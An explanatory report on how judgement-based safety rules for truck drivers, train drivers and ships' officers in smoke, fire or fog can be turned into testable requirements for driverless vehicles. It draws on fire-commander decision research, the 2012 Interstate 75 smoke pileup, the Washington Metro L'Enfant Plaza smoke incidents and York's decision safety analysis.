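# Specifying and verifying situational judgement in autonomous systems that replace human operators

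## What do safety rules ask of a human operator in smoke, fire or fog?

In transport safety, situational judgement is the ability to work out what a situation requires when no rule prescribes the action. Safety law relies on it heavily. The law requires a truck driver who meets smoke, a train driver with a fire on board and a ship's officer in fog to decide how slow is slow enough, whether to stop, and where. These rules are duties of judgement, meaning that they require a decision without prescribing it. For most of the history of motor transport, the operator was a trained person, and lawmakers could leave the details to that person. Developers are now building trucks, cars and trains that run with nobody at the controls, so someone has to write down what the driver used to decide, in terms a machine can follow, and someone has to show that the machine does it. Both jobs start from the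 text of the existing rules.

### The American truck rule

In the United States, eCFR's *§ 392.14 Hazardous conditions; extreme caution* (49 CFR 392.14) requires drivers of trucks and buses in interstate commerce to use extreme caution when hazardous conditions, such as snow, ice, sleet, fog, mist, rain, dust or smoke, impair visibility or traction. Drivers must slow down in such conditions. If conditions become "sufficiently dangerous", they must stop and not set off again until the vehicle can run safely. If obeying these requirements would increase the hazard to passengers, the driver may continue to the nearest point where the passengers are safe. The rule dates from 1968 and was last amended in 1995.

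Any adverse effect on visibility triggers the first two duties, so on a literal reading a light mist is enough. Fire, however, is not on the list. If smoke from a roadside fire blows away from the carriageway, the fire affects neither visibility nor traction. Read literally, the section then does not apply, though most drivers would hesitate to take a petrol tanker past the flames. The exception is also narrow, because it covers passengers but not the people in the car behind, who may run into a truck that has stopped in smoke.

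The word "driver" does not appear in the rule's four sentences, which state that caution "shall be exercised" and speed "shall be reduced" without specifying by whom. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking and bus companies, addressed this in a short piece of guidance, *§392.14 Hazardous conditions; extreme caution*. Asked whether the driver or the company determines that conditions are dangerous enough to stop, FMCSA answered that the driver is clearly responsible both for operating the vehicle safely and for deciding to stop. The guidance does not explain how the driver should make that decision.

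### Trains and ships

UK regulations, as originally made, set out what train drivers must be competent to do. If there is a fire, a driver must be able to decide where to stop the train and help evacuate the passengers if necessary. The driver must also be able to protect the train and summon help after an accident involving people, and to pass on useful information about a fire too big for the driver to control alone. Drivers must also be able to inform the infrastructure manager (the body that runs the track) and assess whether the train can continue and under what conditions.

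Nothing in that list fixes where a burning train should stop. Drivers learn it from training and from knowing the route. A station platform is usually better than open track, and open track is usually better than a tunnel, where smoke collects and evacuation is slow, but the next platform may be too far away for the fire in question. The regulation works as a test of the person. An examiner can put cases to a candidate and hear whether the answers make sense, and nobody has to write the correct answers into law. (What the British rail regulator expects of trains that have no driver is a matter for the later section on stopping and carrying on.)

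Maritime rules come closest to spelling out the judgement required of an operator. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) require every vessel to keep to a safe speed at all times. Rule 6 defines this as a speed at which the ship can take proper and effective action to avoid a collision and can stop within a distance appropriate to the circumstances. The crew must take into account factors including visibility, traffic density, how well the ship turns and stops, wind, sea and current, nearby hazards, and its draught relative to the depth of water. Unusually for an old safety rule, Rule 6 also requires crews with working radar to allow for the sensor's limitations, including the effect of weather and sea state on it and the chance that it will miss small boats or ice.

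Rule 19 governs ships that cannot see one another in or near restricted visibility. A ship under power must have its engines ready for immediate manoeuvre. If the crew hear a fog signal that seems to come from forward of the beam, they must slow to the minimum speed at which the ship can hold its course, unless they have established that there is no risk of collision. They must stop if necessary, and in any case navigate with "extreme caution", the same phrase as in the truck rule, until the danger is over.

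The COLREGs do not specify a safe speed in knots or a threshold for restricted visibility in metres. They define restricted visibility by its causes (fog, mist, falling snow, heavy rain, sandstorms and anything similar), so smoke counts as a similar cause. Rule 2 holds the owner, master and crew answerable for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require. What the rule requires therefore depends partly on professional practice that the text does not spell out.

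### What the operator supplies

An experienced driver is taking a loaded truck down a highway at 65 miles an hour at dusk when she sees tail lights disappear into grey smoke across the lanes half a mile ahead. She guesses from the smoke's colour and movement that it comes from a grass fire. She remembers an exit before the next bridge, checks her mirror for the car that has been following too closely, and begins to slow. If a police officer later asked how she knew to slow down, she might say only that the smoke looked bad.

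Section 392.14 does not mention tail lights, exits or mirrors, or specify what signs a driver should look for and how much smoke is too much. It also doesn't specify how far to slow down, whether to stop in the lane, on the shoulder or beyond the exit, or what has to change before the truck may move again. The rules similarly don't specify how a train driver should choose a stopping place. For a ship's safe speed, the COLREGs list many factors but assign no weights to them.

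Open wording works well enough for a trained person, and there is a decent argument for it. A fixed speed limit for a given visibility would be too strict for an empty truck with new brakes and too lax for a full one on a wet downhill stretch. The driver knows which of the two she is driving. The regulator can also control the result by deciding who may drive and holding that person to account afterwards.

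Those controls assume a human being. Perlman, Bogard and colleagues (2018) reviewed the truck rules for the US Department of Transportation in *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles*, and noted that the rules date from a time when everyone assumed a human would be solely responsible for driving. One of their questions was whether the regulations "assume certain requirements without specifying them". The driver qualifications they reproduce suggest how much is assumed. A driver must be at least 21, have 20/40 vision and a field of view of at least 70 degrees in each eye, and hear a forced whisper at five feet or pass an equivalent test. The driver must also be able to operate the vehicle safely "by reason of experience, training, or both". The minimum road test covers skills such as coupling a trailer, turning, braking and backing. Commercial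 drivers do study bad weather for their licences, but these qualifications don't require a candidate to recognise smoke, or to know that a car that has vanished into it is still there, since almost any adult can do this and nobody needed to write it down.

A machine has no such background unless somebody supplies it. No sensor measures whether conditions are "sufficiently dangerous", and the rule gives programmers no threshold. If a truck slows to 40 miles an hour in thick haze and drives on, a tester reviewing the recording cannot mark it as a pass or a fail from the rule's wording. Two good drivers may judge the same conditions differently, and the law tolerates that. But trucks running the same software all apply the same criterion, so if it is wrong, the whole fleet repeats the error.

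### Requirements, specifications and evidence

To engineers, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do, worded so that someone can check whether the system did it. "Use extreme caution in smoke" is too vague to check. "When smoke crosses the lane, the truck shall slow until it can stop within the distance it can see to be clear" is easier to check, though someone still has to define smoke, seeing and clear. A specification is the complete, organised set of requirements for a system and the assumptions behind them, in enough detail to build from.

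Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification is right, so that a system which meets it does what people need. A system can meet a specification that is wrong. Suppose a specification requires a truck to slow to 30 miles an hour whenever visibility falls below 100 yards (the figures are invented), and the truck does so in each of a thousand tests. The truck has passed verification. But if visibility falls to 20 yards and a loaded truck on wet asphalt cannot stop in that distance, the specification fails validation, and another thousand tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. When a rule requires judgement, most of the difficulty is in validation, because the rule offers so little to check the specification against.

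Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) met the same difficulty in computer science. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, they call a software system reliable to the extent that it consistently meets its requirements, meaning that it makes good decisions in all situations. Often a good decision follows a rule, such as stopping at a red light. In rarer cases it breaks one, as when a car briefly takes the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They leave the question of what makes a decision good outside the paper's scope. That is reasonable for a paper about verification technology, but anyone implementing section 392.14 has to answer the question, because the rule depends almost entirely on it.

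As of 2020, they wrote, nobody could turn written standards into formal specifications that software tools could check, and most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. They also argued that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has the limit wrong, or because speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident. Similarly, a truck that stops in smoke because its cameras have failed looks the same from the roadside as one that has correctly assessed the danger, but only the second gives any reason for confidence about the next fire.

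An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. US regulators use the levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019) sets them out. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system drives and handles its own failures without relying on a person to respond, but only under certain conditions. At Level 5, it does so under all conditions.

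The "certain conditions" of Level 4 are the operational design domain (ODD), the range of circumstances for which the developer designed the system. According to the same notice, an ODD should cover at least road types, geographic area, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and any other constraints. A developer can therefore leave dense smoke out of the ODD, but this removes only part of the problem. A fire can start while the truck is already on the road, and the truck then has to detect that it is leaving its ODD and respond safely, which requires much of the judgement that the exclusion was supposed to make unnecessary.

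A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless truck, one step might be that the truck detects smoke early enough to stop, supported by test results and a description of the conditions tested. This structure lets a sceptical reader find the step the argument most depends on and challenge it.

### When nobody is in the cab

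In 2017 the US regulator FMCSA held that a trained commercial driver must be behind the wheel at all times unless it had granted a waiver or exemption. By 2018 it was reconsidering, because it could find no regulatory text that expressly required this. In the 2019 notice FMCSA announced that, when interpreting its rules, it would no longer assume that the driver is always human or that a human is aboard, if the vehicle has a Level 4 or 5 system and, at Level 4, stays within its ODD.

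That makes the guidance on section 392.14 a little strange, because the driver who decides when conditions are too dangerous to continue may be software. FMCSA left the matter open, asking the public in the same notice whether it should revise its rules to ensure that a truck controlled by an ADS satisfies the operational rules of part 392, which includes section 392.14. As an example, it asked whether the system should have to identify a railway crossing and be able to stop before the tracks. That duty is much easier to specify than caution in smoke because it has a fixed place and a definite action.

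The agency's clearest recent action concerns an equally concrete duty. Section 392.22(b) requires the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning devices, typically reflective triangles, within ten minutes and at set distances along the road. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do that. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that in April 2026 FMCSA invited comments on an autonomous trucking company's petition for a five-year exemption that would let Level 4 trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that later in the year the agency announced it was allowing driverless trucks to use such beacons when stopped on a highway shoulder. The obstacle in that case was physical, since the rule states precisely what to do. A driverless truck is physically able to slow down and stop under section 392.14, but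 that rule does not settle when it should.

FMCSA began asking for public input on a general revision of the truck rules in 2018, issued a further advance notice in 2023, and sent a draft proposal to the White House for review that December. The federal agenda then scheduled publication for August 2026. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the proposal had still not appeared when the Department of Transportation released its national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September. The proposal could amend the driving and operational requirements, among others, but the strategy gives no details of it and no new date. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) describes the strategy as guidance that creates no binding obligations.

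The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicles and their equipment, may end up doing more to define the judgement itself. It plans what the department calls the first objective performance standards for the competence of automated driving systems (ADS). It intends to identify the behaviours that need assessment and devise objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. To test behaviour in smoke this way, the agency would have to decide what counts as a pass, which would settle at least some of what section 392.14 leaves to the driver. Lockridge notes that the agency is still preparing an advance notice and that specific requirements are a long way from final. In the meantime, FMCSA keeps the power it claimed in 2019 to take enforcement action when a truck with an ADS does not operate safely, with or without a person inside.

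## How do skilled operators judge an emergency, and where do they fail?

Anyone who wants to write down what section 392.14 leaves to the driver must first find out how good drivers decide, and asking them directly reveals little. The truck driver who can say only that the smoke looked bad is fairly typical of people who make urgent decisions for a living. Laboratory research was of limited help because many studies gave volunteers unfamiliar problems with nothing at stake. In 1985 the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied the question in fire departments instead.

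### Twenty-six fire commanders

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study funded by the US Army, reports interviews with 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. The commanders averaged 23 years of firefighting, and all had at least 12. They described 32 incidents that had tested them: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

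The researchers then identified 156 decision points, moments at which the commander could have done something else. At 127 of them, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. They compared options at 18 points, just under 12 per cent, and had to construct a new solution at the other 11. The standard theory of the time held that a person facing such a choice lists the options, scores each one against several criteria and takes the winner, but the commanders hardly ever described anything like that. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute, and many of the officers did not think they had made decisions at all.

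Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had handled. The officers deliberated in groups, sometimes for hours, and eventually brought in consultants. Without that fire, the share falls to 10 in 134. So experts do compare options, apparently when they lack relevant experience and have time.

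### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. In the model, a commander arrives, takes in the scene and recognises it as one of a type. This recognition gives the commander goals, a sense of which signs matter, an expectation of what should happen next, and a typical action. If the fit is good, the commander gives the order. If something about the scene is unusual, the commander first imagines carrying out the action there. If the commander foresees a problem, they adjust the action, or drop it and consider the next most typical one. The commander examines only one option at a time, so there is nearly always an action ready if time runs out.

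In one of the rescues, the commander went through the whole sequence. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of a rescue harness, but it fastened at the front, and he could picture the danger of turning her over. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of another way to rig it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slid out of it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Using this method, he had stopped at the first option that looked workable, and he realised only afterwards that he could have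 tied a rope to her wrists.

The expectations matter as much as the action. In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was growing very hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement beneath them. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

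They also looked for simple "if this, then do that" rules that a complete novice could apply safely, and found none. The rule "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" works only for someone who can tell that a roof is about to collapse. One commander at a plastics factory could tell because the roof felt spongy underfoot. He had gone up to check it himself because every roof feels spongy to inexperienced firefighters.

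### Getting the knowledge out of people

These interviews were an early form of what Klein's group later called the critical decision method. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then went back through it to build a timeline, and at each decision point asked what the officer had seen, what else he could have done and why he had not done it. The later form of the method adds "what if" questions, such as what a beginner would have missed. The interviews can produce specific details that an engineer can use, such as a sign to watch, the direction in which it should change and a time limit. The commander at the plastics factory, for example, expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the seat of the fire. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

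Goal-directed task analysis, developed by the American engineer Mica Endsley, starts from the job instead of the incident. Analysts ask experts what their goals are, what they must decide to reach each goal, and what they need to know for each decision. They sort that knowledge into what the operator must perceive, what it means, and what will happen next. Suppose a truck driver's goal is to avoid hitting anything hidden in smoke. She has to perceive that the tail lights ahead are fading, understand that the car is still there and how far her loaded truck will travel before it stops, and project where the smoke will be when she reaches it. These requirements are the same whether the information comes through eyes or a camera, so the method appeals to people designing a replacement for the driver.

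Incident interviews and task analysis both miss things. Workers recall unusual events more fully than routine ones, so an interview will seldom reveal something as obvious as the fact that a hidden car is still in the lane. Workers also can't put some of their knowledge into words, and nobody has described a spongy roof well enough for a stranger to recognise one. In the fire study, the researchers inferred many of the decision points and sometimes suggested the alternatives to officers who had been aware of none. They also had no formal check on whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. Task analysis avoids the quirks of one person's memory, but it lists what an operator should ideally know, which may differ from what anyone attends to under pressure.

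For a specification, the most serious gap is that Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly. They acknowledge that some of the decisions were mistakes. An engineer who copies an expert's pattern of recognition also copies its errors, unless someone checks the outcomes separately. Both methods also largely examine one role at a time, so they can miss failures that happen between people.

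### What goes missing with the operator

In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (2009), Alexander, Herbert and Kelly argued that following a real procedure takes large leaps of interpretation and judgement. They called it "quite wrong" to picture operators as followers of procedures, as many people do, including some safety engineers. That picture is convenient because it lets a safety analyst treat a person as a somewhat unreliable machine.

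Standard procedure at a house fire is to put water on the seat of the fire. One of the fire commanders did this by going in through the front, and never considered taking the hose round the back and breaking a window. That might have got water onto the fire sooner, but it would also have driven the fire further into the house. A crew working from the back could have followed the same procedure and made matters worse.

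Alexander and colleagues then considered a bolder claim, that safety depends on improvisation that no procedure could capture. The claim comes from resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people keep complex systems working when events depart from the plan. If it is right, removing the operator removes a source of safety that probably isn't on any list of functions for the machine to perform. Alexander and colleagues thought engineers understood little of what operators already do, and cited as an example the paper strips that air traffic controllers use to track flights. An experiment had found few problems when controllers worked without the strips for a short time, but it did not examine the many uses that a later observational study found.

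The fire study solidly supports the first claim, that procedures need interpretation. The claim about improvisation is harder to assess because people tend to remember the improvisations that worked. Alexander and colleagues were wary of it themselves. They wrote that people are "unreasonably glorified" as often as they are unfairly maligned, and that an analyst should not answer every hazard by saying that the operator will prevent it.

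A designer also can't simply keep a person in reserve for whatever the machine can't judge. The same paper warns that someone who has little to do most of the time will struggle when suddenly asked to act. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, analysed the tasks of Swedish train drivers and concluded that drivers who supervise an automated train face more boredom and fatigue and gradually lose skill. This loss would also erode the experience that the interview methods rely on, which is a reason to interview drivers while they still drive.

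### Interstate 75, 2012

Early on 29 January 2012, wildfire smoke and fog covered Interstate 75 at Paynes Prairie, a low, unlit stretch south of Gainesville, Florida. After a nonfatal three-car crash, the Florida Highway Patrol closed the road and monitored it for three hours, according to AAA Foundation (2017), a road-safety research body. The patrol reopened the road after visibility improved. Soon afterwards, the smoke returned, about 25 vehicles crashed and 11 people died.

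The governor ordered a review by the Florida Department of Law Enforcement (FDLE). Fox News (2014) reports that the review found a sergeant had wanted to keep the road closed. A lieutenant overruled him because visibility had improved and because the lieutenant worried about keeping the highway shut. The lieutenant had no formal training in reopening roads and did not know the procedures, according to The Washington Times (2012). Jax Daily Record's *FDLE* (2012) adds that a trooper had warned that smoke could quickly roll back onto the road. The patrol's communications centre had not passed on how severe the smoke was, and too few officers watched it after the reopening, according to The Alligator, a Gainesville newspaper. FDLE found no crime and concluded that the officers had done what they believed was right.

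In Endsley's terms, the lieutenant perceived the road correctly, since visibility had improved, but failed at projection. A clear view at one moment is weak evidence of what visibility will be over the next half-hour when a fire is still burning nearby. The National Weather Service's *Central Florida Super Fog Carnage on Interstate -4* recounts a similar case from January 2008, when smoke from a planned burn mixed with fog on another Florida interstate, where 70 vehicles collided and five people died. Yet in 2012 the patrol had no effective guidelines for poor visibility, according to FDLE's findings in Police Magazine's *Fla. Troopers' Mistakes Highlighted in 10-Vehicle Pileup*.

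That August, the patrol argued that it would probably have made the same decision even with every measure FDLE recommended in place (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Florida Marks I-75 Crash Anniversary; Tragedy Triggers Safety Measures, Lawsuits*, 2013). The patrol had an obvious interest in saying so. But if it was right, better training and guidance would not have been enough while one officer's reading of the visibility still decided whether the road reopened. A firmer rule might have required the road to stay clear for a set period before reopening, with patrols in place to close it again at the first sign of smoke.

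The patrol also blamed the drivers. Some had been drinking, and some stopped in the travel lanes, according to Jax Daily Record's *Drivers bear much fault in fatal I-75 crash* (2012). Stopping when you can't see is a natural reaction, but it endangers the traffic behind. The exception in section 392.14 does not cover that danger.

The case gives evidence both for and against the York argument. People reopened the road, but others who saw the same smoke that night recognised what was likely to happen. Those others were a human source of safety, but the people who reopened the road outranked them.

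### L'Enfant Plaza, 2015 and after

The Washington case differs because a clear rule already existed. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the city's Metro, had a standing procedure, SOP #6, that required controllers to stop all trains in both directions at the first report of smoke. On 12 January 2015 an electrical fault filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station with smoke, and the controllers did not stop the trains. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes the sequence in *L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016). Controllers told the driver of a train carrying passengers to look for smoke, which was WMATA's routine response to such reports. Another train, number 302, with about 380 people aboard, ran into heavy smoke and stopped. Its driver asked to go back to the station,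 but the controllers had let the next train in there, and the power failed before he could return. Station fans then drew smoke over the trapped train. One passenger died and 91 people were injured.

Two points are less certain than the rest. HeraldNet's *Feds* reports that the NTSB's chairman said there was no evidence that anyone had sent train 302 itself to investigate; its driver had continued into the tunnel despite the smoke. NBC Washington's *NTSB Releases Probable Cause for Fatal L'Enfant Plaza Tunnel Incident* reports that Metro disputed the finding that it commonly used passenger trains to investigate smoke. Neither point affects the NTSB's central conclusion that train 302 would not have been trapped if WMATA had followed its own procedure. The controllers needed only to take a report of smoke at face value, without improvising.

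WMATA had difficulty ending its use of passenger trains to investigate smoke. The NTSB recommended in 2016 that it stop, and WMATA replied in October 2017 that it had revised the procedure, according to STATter911's *Metro passengers sent towards track fire* (2019), a report on a later incident of the same kind. In February 2020, workers at L'Enfant Plaza set fire to a filter in some computer equipment while using a grinder to cut a lock off a locker. They opened the door of the equipment room, and smoke drifted into the tunnel. By then SOP #6 required controllers to empty a train before sending it to inspect light smoke, but they sent one with passengers aboard. *Fire/Smoke at L’Enfant Plaza Station* (2020), by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the system's safety regulator, records a manager's explanation that the train could proceed because the smoke was in the room, and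 so not in the station or on the track. The driver was instructed to check for anything unusual, and the instructions did not mention smoke.

WMSC (2021) found that controllers responding to a smoke report at another station, Capitol Heights, had asked a driver whether he had seen "brake dust". A control centre staff member told investigators that they had been taught not to use the word "smoke".

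Alexander and colleagues were right that following a procedure takes interpretation, but here the staff used interpretation to avoid following the procedure. After the 2020 incident, the regulator concluded that sending passengers from a safe place through reported smoke "is not something that can be left to discretion".

Controllers followed the firmer practice on 8 December 2025, when a driver reported a fire on the electrified rail just outside L'Enfant Plaza. WMSC's *Evacuation for Life Safety Reasons at L'Enfant Plaza Station* (2026) recounts that they held the approaching trains, emptied one, had its driver switch off the ventilation and sent it in with a supervisor aboard. He smelled burning but saw nothing. Investigators later found that the train's forward camera had recorded sparks, which died out by themselves. Meanwhile the station manager had begun evacuating the upper platforms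 on his own initiative. When he asked the control centre whether to clear the whole station, controllers replied that the station was closed, and he took that as a yes. The regulator judged the evacuation unnecessary. It caused passengers some inconvenience but hurt nobody. It is hard to blame the manager much, since firefighters were already in the station and the control centre had not answered him clearly. The instructions about trains had worked, but there was confusion over who could order people out and in what words.

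### What a specification should copy

The most useful thing to copy from skilled operators is their use of expectations. A commander who expects smoke to whiten within a minute can tell that he has misread the fire if it doesn't. A driverless truck needs similar expectations. If it slows because it has classified a grey patch as thin mist, the specification should state what its sensors ought to detect over the next few seconds, and require the truck to treat the patch as something worse if they don't. Two other habits are worth copying. Commanders have an action ready while they keep looking, and they check that it suits the particular place before committing to it.

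Designers have less reason to copy the habit of examining one option at a time and taking the first that seems workable. Klein and colleagues thought that people under such time pressure probably could not do otherwise. A computer may be able to compare dozens of stopping places in the time a driver takes to think of one. If it can, it should do so, provided it keeps a safe fallback ready meanwhile.

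Common practice is a poor guide unless somebody has checked its results. Recordings of Washington's control centre before 2015 would have taught a machine to send passengers to look for smoke, and experienced staff might have described this in an interview as the normal thing to do. (Whether ordinary human performance should serve as the legal pass mark is a separate question, for the section on how good the machine's judgement must be.)

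The specification should copy operators' discretion only in some situations. Where waiting does little harm and a wrong guess can kill, as with a train outside a smoky tunnel, it should fix the response and not let the machine override it. It must then define the conditions that trigger the response so that they include smoke in a side room with an open door. A credible warning from a person should also trigger the response, even when the machine's own sensors show nothing, because on Interstate 75 the warning was correct and the view of the road was misleading. For choosing where to stop a truck in traffic, the specification has to reproduce some of the driver's judgement, because the right place depends on the bridge ahead and the car behind.

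## How is a duty to use judgement broken down into requirements?

A specification for a driverless truck has to cover what section 392.14 leaves to the driver. The natural way to begin is to divide the rule into parts that an engineer can treat separately. Its four sentences contain five such parts: the trigger condition (the circumstances in which the rule applies), the duty to slow down, the point at which slowing is no longer enough, the condition for setting off again, and the exception for passengers.

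### Section 392.14 in five parts

The table illustrates one possible breakdown for smoke, which no regulator has adopted. "Clear distance" means the length of road ahead that the truck's sensors can confirm to be empty. Where a requirement mentions a "set" value, a developer still has to choose a figure and defend it before a tester can use the requirement.

| Part of the rule | Testable requirement | Measurement needed | What the driver supplied silently |
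|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The truck shall treat conditions as hazardous within a set time after its clear distance or tyre grip falls below a set value, or after it receives a credible warning of smoke or fire ahead. | Clear distance; tyre grip; the time a warning arrived | Smelling smoke before seeing it; understanding a bystander's shout; knowing that a car hidden by smoke is still there |
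| Graded response | While conditions are hazardous, the truck shall keep to a speed from which it can stop within its clear distance. It shall slow gently enough for the vehicle behind to avoid it, unless harder braking is the only way to prevent a collision. | Stopping distance for the load, slope and surface; clear distance; speed of the vehicle behind and the gap to it | The feel of the load and brakes; a glance in the mirror; a guess at whether the driver behind is paying attention |
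| Stopping threshold | When the permitted speed falls below a set minimum, or an emergency worker signals it to halt, the truck shall stop at the best place on a set ranking (such as exit, shoulder, lane) that it can reach at a permitted speed. | Permitted speed; position of exits and shoulders; recognition of hand signals | Memory of the road ahead; knowing that fire crews may need the shoulder to get through and may lay hoses across the lanes |
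| Condition for resuming | The truck shall stay stopped until the clear distance along the whole affected stretch has exceeded a set value for a set period, and no closure or instruction to wait is in force. | Visibility over time, including beyond the truck's own view; status of closures and instructions | Noticing that the fire is still burning upwind; seeing the crew roll up their hoses |
| Exception | If people are aboard, and stopping would expose them to more smoke, heat or gas than continuing, the truck may continue at a permitted speed to the nearest place where they are safe. | Whether anyone is aboard; smoke, heat and gas here and further on | Knowing who is aboard and how they are coping; weighing one bad place against another |

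Even this simple version involves legal choices. The rule applies even in a light mist, but the first requirement applies only once a set value is reached, so a truck that drives through thin haze at full speed could meet the specification and still break the law as written. The developer can avoid this by adding a milder first stage, or can argue that no court would read the rule so strictly. The requirement is wider than the rule in one respect, because a credible warning can also trigger it, which makes sense after Interstate 75.

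It is hard to measure whether a stopped truck can safely resume driving. The truck can measure visibility where it stands, but the danger may be half a mile ahead. The requirement therefore depends on information from other sources, such as roadside cameras, other trucks or the highway patrol. If none is available, the truck either waits for a person or resumes based on the same kind of evidence that misled the lieutenant in Florida.

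The exception covers only passengers, so on a literal reading it never applies to a driverless freight truck, which would have to stop even in a traffic lane once conditions became dangerous enough. The stopping requirement addresses this by ranking the places where the truck may stop. That seems a fair reading of a rule that does not specify where to stop, but the developer should record it as their own interpretation.

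Requirements derived from the rule's wording omit whatever the rule omits, such as a roadside fire whose smoke blows the other way. Safety engineers usually start from the harm instead. *Defining safety requirements*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, advises developers to derive high-level requirements from an understanding of how hazards arise, and to refine them later. A developer needs both starting points, because the truck has to comply with the rule and also be safe in situations the rule doesn't cover.

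### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022), also from York, sets out a method for finding those hazards. It describes an autonomous system as one that, in a continuous cycle, senses its surroundings, understands them by building a model from the sensor data and other information, decides how to respond, and acts on the decision. In older systems, either a person did the understanding and deciding, or designers wrote fixed rules in advance and a person oversaw the result. Safety analysts could treat poor decisions as a human problem and deal with them through training, procedures and supervision, but when the system replaces the person, analysts have to treat poor decisions as a technical problem.

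Suppose a truck drives into smoke at 60 miles an hour and hits a stopped car. Any of the following failures could have caused the crash, and each needs a different repair. The camera may have produced no usable image (sensing). The software may have had a good image but classified the smoke as a shadow on the road (understanding). It may have recognised the smoke but treated 60 as an acceptable speed (deciding), or it may have sent the command to brake when the brakes were too hot to respond (acting).

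Understanding and deciding are the easiest parts to confuse. Osborne and colleagues separate the question of whether an object is in the vehicle's path from the question of what to do about it. The requirement "The truck shall respond appropriately to smoke" mixes the two, so a team whose truck fails the test will not know which part of the software to fix. In the table, the trigger condition mostly concerns sensing and understanding, and the graded response mostly concerns deciding.

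The understanding stage is particularly difficult for conventional safety analysis. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) argue that established methods are not well matched to sensors and machine learning, which can miss real objects or report ones that don't exist. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues hold that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additions, especially where machine learning is used for perception and decision-making.

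### How a wrong decision leads to harm

Decision safety analysis, the York method, has five steps. First, analysts list the features of the environment that matter to a task. Second, they find the points where the system has to make a decision and list its options at each. Third, they combine each option with each possible situation and each estimate the system might have of that situation. Fourth, they work out the outcome of each combination. Finally, they write requirements or change the design to prevent the harmful outcomes.

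In the worked example, a small robot delivering packages in a university building approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. The robot can continue at the same speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait. The analysis combines each action with whether the corner exists and whether the robot believes it does. This gives 16 combinations, 14 of which appear in the published table. If the corner exists and the robot does not know about it, continuing at the same speed is hazardous. If the robot believes in a corner that does not exist, stopping may also be unsafe because it would be sudden. The analysts marked one combination, in which the robot takes another route without knowing about the corner, as safe but based on a mistaken understanding.

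They derived six requirements from this one decision. One limits the robot to 0.25 metres a second when it approaches a blind corner. Another requires the building's own control system to enforce lower speeds near corners. That works for walls but not for temporary obstructions, such as a bag left against a desk. For those, the robot has to detect, perhaps with a depth camera, that it can't see as far as it normally can at that spot. Smoke is like a temporary blind corner, and the clear distance in the table follows the same idea. The truck only has to detect that it can't see road it would normally see, and can slow down without identifying the smoke.

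Another of the six requirements is that the robot shall not falsely detect blind corners. No sensor system can meet this requirement as written, since every detector raises some false alarms. A tester would need a permitted false-alarm rate and the conditions in which it applies. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints are hard to define and leave them to later work.

The same analysis gives a different result when the truck stops. When the robot correctly detects a corner, the analysts class stopping and waiting as safe but inefficient. But if the truck correctly detects smoke and stops in its lane, the next vehicle may not see it and may hit it. The analysts save effort by dropping safe outcomes before they study causes in detail, so a team that carried the label "safe" over from the corridor to the highway would discard some of its most dangerous cases.

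The York table also has no column for time, yet a truck may reach the right decision about smoke three seconds too late. Railway engineers working for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, cover timing by asking what happens if each function runs when it should not, fails to run, runs early, runs late or runs incorrectly. For "slow down for smoke", a truck that fails to slow enters the smoke at full speed, and one that slows late brakes hard inside it, where following drivers cannot see its lights. A truck that slows too early, a mile before a thin plume, becomes an obstacle on a clear road. If it slows when there is no smoke, it surprises the driver behind, and if it slows to the wrong speed, it may still hit the car. Each of these failures needs its own requirement, and the table above covers only some of them. For example, it limits late decisions but not false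 alarms.

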